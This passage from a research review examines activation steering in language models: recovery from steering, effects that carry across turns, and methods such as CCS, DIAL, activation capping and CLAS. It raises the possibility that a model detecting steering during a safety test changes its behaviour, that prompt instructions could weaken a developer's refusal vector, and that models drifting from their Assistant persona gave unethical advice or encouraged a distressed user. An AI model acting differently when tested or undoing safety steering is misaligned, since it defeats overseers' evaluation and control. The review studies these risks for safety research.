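McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering could be good or bad for safety. A model that recovers is safer when an attacker with access to its activations steers it towards harmful behaviour, but the same tendency could undo a developer's steering towards honesty or refusal. The model has no evident way to distinguish an attacker's steering from a developer's.

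The recovery experiments included neither case, since they used only irrelevant topics. The researchers left out abstract latents because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal, and vectors for honesty or refusal are fairly abstract. If off-topic text triggers a restart, models should resist a refusal vector most when it makes them refuse something harmless, like a cake recipe, because the refusal obviously doesn't fit the request. Refusing a dangerous request would look normal. Recovery may also protect against attackers less than it first appears, since a vector that makes a model comply with a harmful request produces text that answers the question. The model would then have nothing to correct unless the harmful content itself triggered a restart.

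Researchers sometimes steer a model during a safety test so that it behaves as though it were in normal use. Rivera and Africa warn that a model able to detect the steering vector could change its behaviour in response, which would make the test unreliable even if the model couldn't resist the steering.

Recovery, at 3.8%, is too rare to be much of a defence or an obstacle. But the instruction to get back on track raised the rate to 14.8%, and a user could put the same instruction in a prompt. Nobody has tested whether that would weaken a developer's safety vector, but adding the instruction to prompts for a model steered towards refusal would be an easy way to check.

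## Steering across many turns of conversation

A steered model sometimes restarted its answer after reading its own off-topic text. In a conversation, such text can influence the model for longer, because every reply stays in the context for all later ones. Each reply becomes an in-context example of either the steered behaviour or the alternative. Steering may also leave a trace that isn't visible in the text, because the key-value cache holds keys and values that the model computed while the vector was active.

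Most steering experiments score one reply to one prompt, so they can't detect either effect.

### Carry-over through text and through the cache

The additive equation for personas can illustrate how a model's earlier replies could affect later ones. With the invented numbers used earlier, the log odds are −4 + $m$ + √$N$, so when $m$ is 4, the first reply has a 50% chance of showing the persona. If it does, it counts as one example and raises the chance for the next reply to 73%. After four such replies, the chance is 88%. If a reply without the persona counts equally in the other direction, four of those lower the chance to 12%. The same vector could therefore establish the persona in one conversation and fail to in another, depending on how the first few replies happened to turn out. This is only an illustration, since Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to questionnaire answers,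 not to a model's own replies.

Steering can persist through the key-value cache after the developer switches the vector off. If the developer steers every token the model writes and the software keeps the cache for the next turn, new tokens still attend to the altered entries. If the software discards the cache and processes the transcript again without the vector, the earlier steering affects later turns only through the text it produced.

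The one-off cache edits of Belitsky and colleagues and *Knowledge Packs* show that cached states can carry steering on their own. (*Knowledge Packs* doesn't edit the keys because the model rotates each key to mark its token's position, and adding vectors to rotated keys damages them.) But both methods use edits designed for the cache, so they don't show how much of an ordinary steering vector's effect passes through it.

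A researcher could separate the two effects by switching the vector off for the next reply and varying what came before it. The table shows what would carry over in each case.

| Earlier replies | Cache computed with the vector | Cache computed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Written with steering | Text and cache | Text only |
| Written without steering | Cache only | Neither |

McKenzie and colleagues tested the text-only case within a single answer. The longest test of steering in dialogue ran for 20 turns, but it kept the cache throughout and so did not include the text-only case.

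### Twenty turns with a fixed vector

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran that test on Qwen3-8B to evaluate a method of their own, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS). It tries to remove irrelevant content from the steering vector. If the texts used to extract a vector share a topic as well as the target concept, their average activation reflects both. CCS takes the concept's mean activation $\mu_t$, subtracts the mean $\mu_G$ over all the concepts in the dataset, and keeps only part of the result:

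$$v=WW^{\top}(\mu_t-\mu_G)$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions along which activations for the target concept vary most, with a penalty for directions along which activations for the other concepts also vary. In a check on ten concepts, the researchers took about 90% of the extraction texts from one group of topics. Without filtering, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. With filtering, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

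The dialogue test used five concepts, including islands, textures and negative reviews of art. It ran 30 conversations for each method. Each conversation opened with an ordinary request and continued with 19 fixed follow-up messages that made sense only in light of the earlier turns. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

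The table shows the percentage of replies that met each standard, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three. RepE and PCA add vectors based on the directions in which activations vary most. Linear-AcT and SEA transform the activations in other ways. The system prompt contained a single instruction to work the concept into the model's replies.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
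|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| RepE | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| PCA | 9 → 4 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 |
| SEA | 2 → 0 | 100 → 98 | 2 → 0 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

CAA kept the concept in about half of the replies throughout the conversation but made them less fluent, which accounted for the whole decline. With the system prompt, the replies were perfectly fluent but mentioned the concept less often as the conversation went on.

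Xenos and colleagues attribute CAA's collapse to repetition loops under a persistent cache. They don't trace how the loops start, but known effects could explain it. Steering makes a few words much more likely. Once the model has written a phrase twice, attention heads that copy earlier text make a third occurrence even more likely, and the whole passage can be copied in the next turn. The model also always chose its most probable token, with no penalty for repetition, so no random choice could break a loop. Unsteered replies stayed fluent under the same settings, so the settings alone were not enough to cause the loops. It is still unknown whether the loops depend on the repeated words or on the steered cache.

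Steering strength is another likely cause. The researchers chose each method's settings by its performance on the first turn, where strong steering does the least harm. In their separate single-turn test on the same model, the best CAA vector was 0.9 or 1 times as long as the activation it was added to for four of these five concepts. For CCS, the ratio was between 0.5 and 0.7 for all five. If the dialogue test used similar strengths, CAA disturbed the model much more at every token. CAA may have needed the extra strength if its direction was less accurate, but a weaker vector might have stayed effective for more turns.

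CCS did better than the system prompt by the end, though its fluency had also begun to fall. The nine-point gap amounts to about eight replies, from only 30 conversations. A score of 1 for the concept allows a brief or awkward mention. The judge rated relevance to the user's request only on the first turn, so in later turns a fluent paragraph about islands could pass without answering the question.

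### Instructions that fade

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which personas set by a system prompt faded within a few turns as the model paid less attention to the prompt. A steering vector added at every token doesn't depend on the model's attention to a prompt.

*DIAL* (2026) tries to give written instructions the same advantage. It trains a small add-on network, which receives the instruction separately and edits the model's activations at every token. During training, the network learns to imitate a mixture of the model's predictions with and without the instruction in its prompt:

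$$\pi_\alpha\propto\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\alpha}$$

This is a straight line through the two predictions in log odds. If the log odds of a behaviour are −2 without the instruction and 1 with it, then $\alpha$ = 0.5 gives −0.5, $\alpha$ = 1 gives 1 and $\alpha$ = 2 gives 4. The method therefore converts the effect of text in the context into a steering edit with adjustable strength. The network's input is the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations, so the instruction does not get farther away as the conversation grows.

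Although the training used only single replies, *DIAL* reports an advantage in multi-turn conversations, where an instruction given once tends to lose its effect. An instruction that the user or developer restates at every turn is a harder comparison, because it stays recent. As with CCS, the evidence comes from the people who designed the method.

Single-turn results suggest that restating an instruction may still work better for precise requests. On instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a given format, Gemma 2 9B succeeded 72.8% of the time with the instruction in its prompt and at most 53.8% with the steering network alone. Using both raised the success rate to about 77%. For personas, where a general tendency is enough, the network at its highest setting almost matched the prompt, scoring 91.4 out of 100 compared with 92.5.

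### How conversations move the model's persona

Conversations can also change a model's behaviour without steering. To track this, Lu and colleagues recorded activations from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average when the model answered in its default persona. The resulting CAA-style vector, which they call the Assistant Axis, points towards that default persona.

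Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or the user pressed them about their own nature. This happened whichever model played the user.

The model's position after each turn seems to depend more on the latest user message than on its previous position. The content of the message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply ended up, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous one. This doesn't look like a steady accumulation of evidence, in which each message would push the model a certain distance from wherever it was and the message's content should predict that distance. The history still has an indirect influence, since what a user writes depends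 on what the model has just said.

In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. Ordinary requests for explanations then moved it back towards the Assistant end, after which it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns.

Models are similarly sensitive to recent text in much longer sessions. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context at 12 points in a real coding session of 1,242 user turns, then asked models an unrelated question, such as which programming language they liked best. The control was meaningless text of the same length. Compared with the control, the real session made 17 of 23 models less assistant-like by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale, often because they stated a preference instead of denying that they had any. The change sometimes appeared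 by the first point measured and did not grow steadily. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had comparable effects, so the change didn't depend on one particular history.

This is compatible with the stable coding conversations in the 15-turn test, where the researchers measured activations while the model was still discussing code. Ding and colleagues changed the subject first and measured only behaviour. They also found that one short exchange, containing a reminder of the model's identity and a single worked example, restored the usual manner in nearly every model they tested, even after thousands of steps. Control exchanges suggest that the interruption itself accounts for some of the recovery.

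### Capping an activation

Since the models often stay near the Assistant end without help, constant steering would be unnecessary much of the time. Lu and colleagues instead use activation capping, which acts only when the activation falls below a threshold $\tau$ along the axis:

$$h'=h+\max(\tau-v\cdot h,\;0)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose $v$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $\tau$ = 2. An activation of (−1, 3) has a projection of 1 on the axis, which is 1 below $\tau$. Capping adds 1 × $v$, which gives (−0.2, 3.6) and raises the projection to 2. The table compares capping with adding 1 × $v$ every time.

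| Projection before | After capping | After adding a constant vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | −1 |

The constant vector changes an activation that needed no correction and corrects the one furthest away too little. Capping adds exactly the missing amount, so it makes a larger correction when the context shifts the activation further. Examples can't outweigh a cap along its own direction, just as they can't outweigh the component that Minder and colleagues set to a fixed value, though they may still affect the model in other ways.

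The researchers applied the cap to eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the later part of the model. On 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona willing to do harm, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

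Capping probably makes small changes to many replies that would have been harmless anyway, because the best threshold was close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies. The axis also measures only distance from the Assistant, not harm. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon.

Capping also worked in several long conversations. Without it, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience, and Llama missed signs that another user was suicidal. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, the models responded more carefully. But the models wrote new replies from the first turn, so the earlier bad replies were not in the context. The replays therefore test whether capping prevents drift, but not whether it can reverse it. To test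 reversal, one could keep the original replies for the first ten turns and switch capping on at the eleventh.

### Computing the strength from the activation

Capping needs someone to choose a threshold. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the model to set the strength for itself, using a method they call CLAS:

$$h'=h+\big(c\cdot[h,1]\big)\,d$$

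The steering direction $d$ comes from a probe, as usual. The steering strength is the dot product of a "sensing vector" $c$ and the current activation, with a 1 appended to the activation so that $c$ can include a constant term. With $c$ = (−0.5, 0, 1), for example, the activation (−1, 1) gets a strength of 1.5, (−5, 1) gets 3.5 and (4, 1) gets −1. Each layer has its own $c$. The researchers learn these vectors from ten prompts paired with the desired responses, while the model's weights and the steering directions stay fixed.

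CLAS was tested on 11 tasks, including refusing toxic requests, reasoning step by step and translating text. The prompt did not ask for any of the 11. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | Fixed strength, random direction | CLAS, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 35.6 | 65.6 |
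| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 46.5 |

The benefit depended on the task. Success on step-by-step maths rose from 42% to 76%, but refusal stayed at about 95% and positive sentiment at about 87%. A fixed steering strength is apparently enough when the same general tendency suits every token.

Responding to context may not explain all of the improvement, because CLAS could also set a different strength for each layer, while the fixed-strength method used the same strength at every layer. DSAS, an earlier adaptive method that scales a single fixed strength up or down according to a probe, did no better than fixed steering on average.

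More surprisingly, a random direction with learned strengths did better on Qwen than a carefully chosen direction with a fixed strength. The results with random directions show that much of the performance of CLAS comes from the sensing vector. The term $(c\cdot h)\,d$ is a trained linear function of the activation, so it can be useful even if $d$ has no meaning of its own. Good performance under CLAS is therefore weak evidence that $d$ represents the concept it is named after.

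### Weakened and reversed vectors

Capping and CLAS can both compensate for a context that pulls the activation away from the desired behaviour, because both can push harder when the activation is further off. But if steering has the reverse of its usual effect, as it did after the chakras conversation, pushing harder in the usual direction would move the model further from the desired behaviour.

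Capping can't correct this because it never pushes in the negative direction, but CLAS in principle can. Suppose that each unit of a vector raises the log odds by 1 in ordinary conversation but lowers them by 1 during a role play, and that the second coordinate of the activation is 1 in ordinary conversation and −1 in the role play. With $c$ = (0, 1.5, 0), the strength is 1.5 in ordinary conversation and −1.5 in the role play, so the log odds rise by 1.5 in both.

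There is some evidence that a sensing vector can learn to change sign. When Hsu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B fill in a form with several fields, CLAS used a single direction per layer to make the sentiment of one field more positive and that of another more negative. But the goal in that test changed between fields. When correcting a reversal, the goal stays the same while the steering vector's effect changes, so the sensing vector would need training examples from conversations with and without the reversal to learn when to switch.

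It would also need a reliable way to tell which conversation it is in. Lampinen and colleagues found that a factuality probe could rank false answers above true ones after a role play, and a sensing vector reads activations much as a probe does, so it may have the same problem. A cap has a similar weakness. If a conversation changes what a high projection means, the activation can look normal while the behaviour is abnormal, and capping will do nothing.

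*DIAL* uses the same rule as capping but predicts a new direction and threshold for every token, then adjusts the length of the result. It could therefore use a different direction during a role play instead of reversing the old one, but its single-turn training would not have taught it to do so.

No published work seems to test any of these methods against a long series of examples of the opposite behaviour. The closest is the capping experiment on harmful personas, which used instructions rather than examples. The follow-up messages in the 20-turn test were neutral, so they did not push the model away from the concept.

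The persona questionnaires would make a good test. A researcher could fill the prompt with up to 128 answers that show a persona, apply a cap that limits movement towards it, and compare the cap with a constant vector. If the log odds stopped rising as the prompt grew, the examples must act mainly along the capped direction. If they kept rising, the examples would be affecting the answer by another route, such as heads in later layers that copy the demonstrated answers. Training CLAS once with short prompts and once with long ones, then running both versions on the same questionnaire prompts, would show whether it can learn to resist examples or only does well in contexts like those it was trained on.
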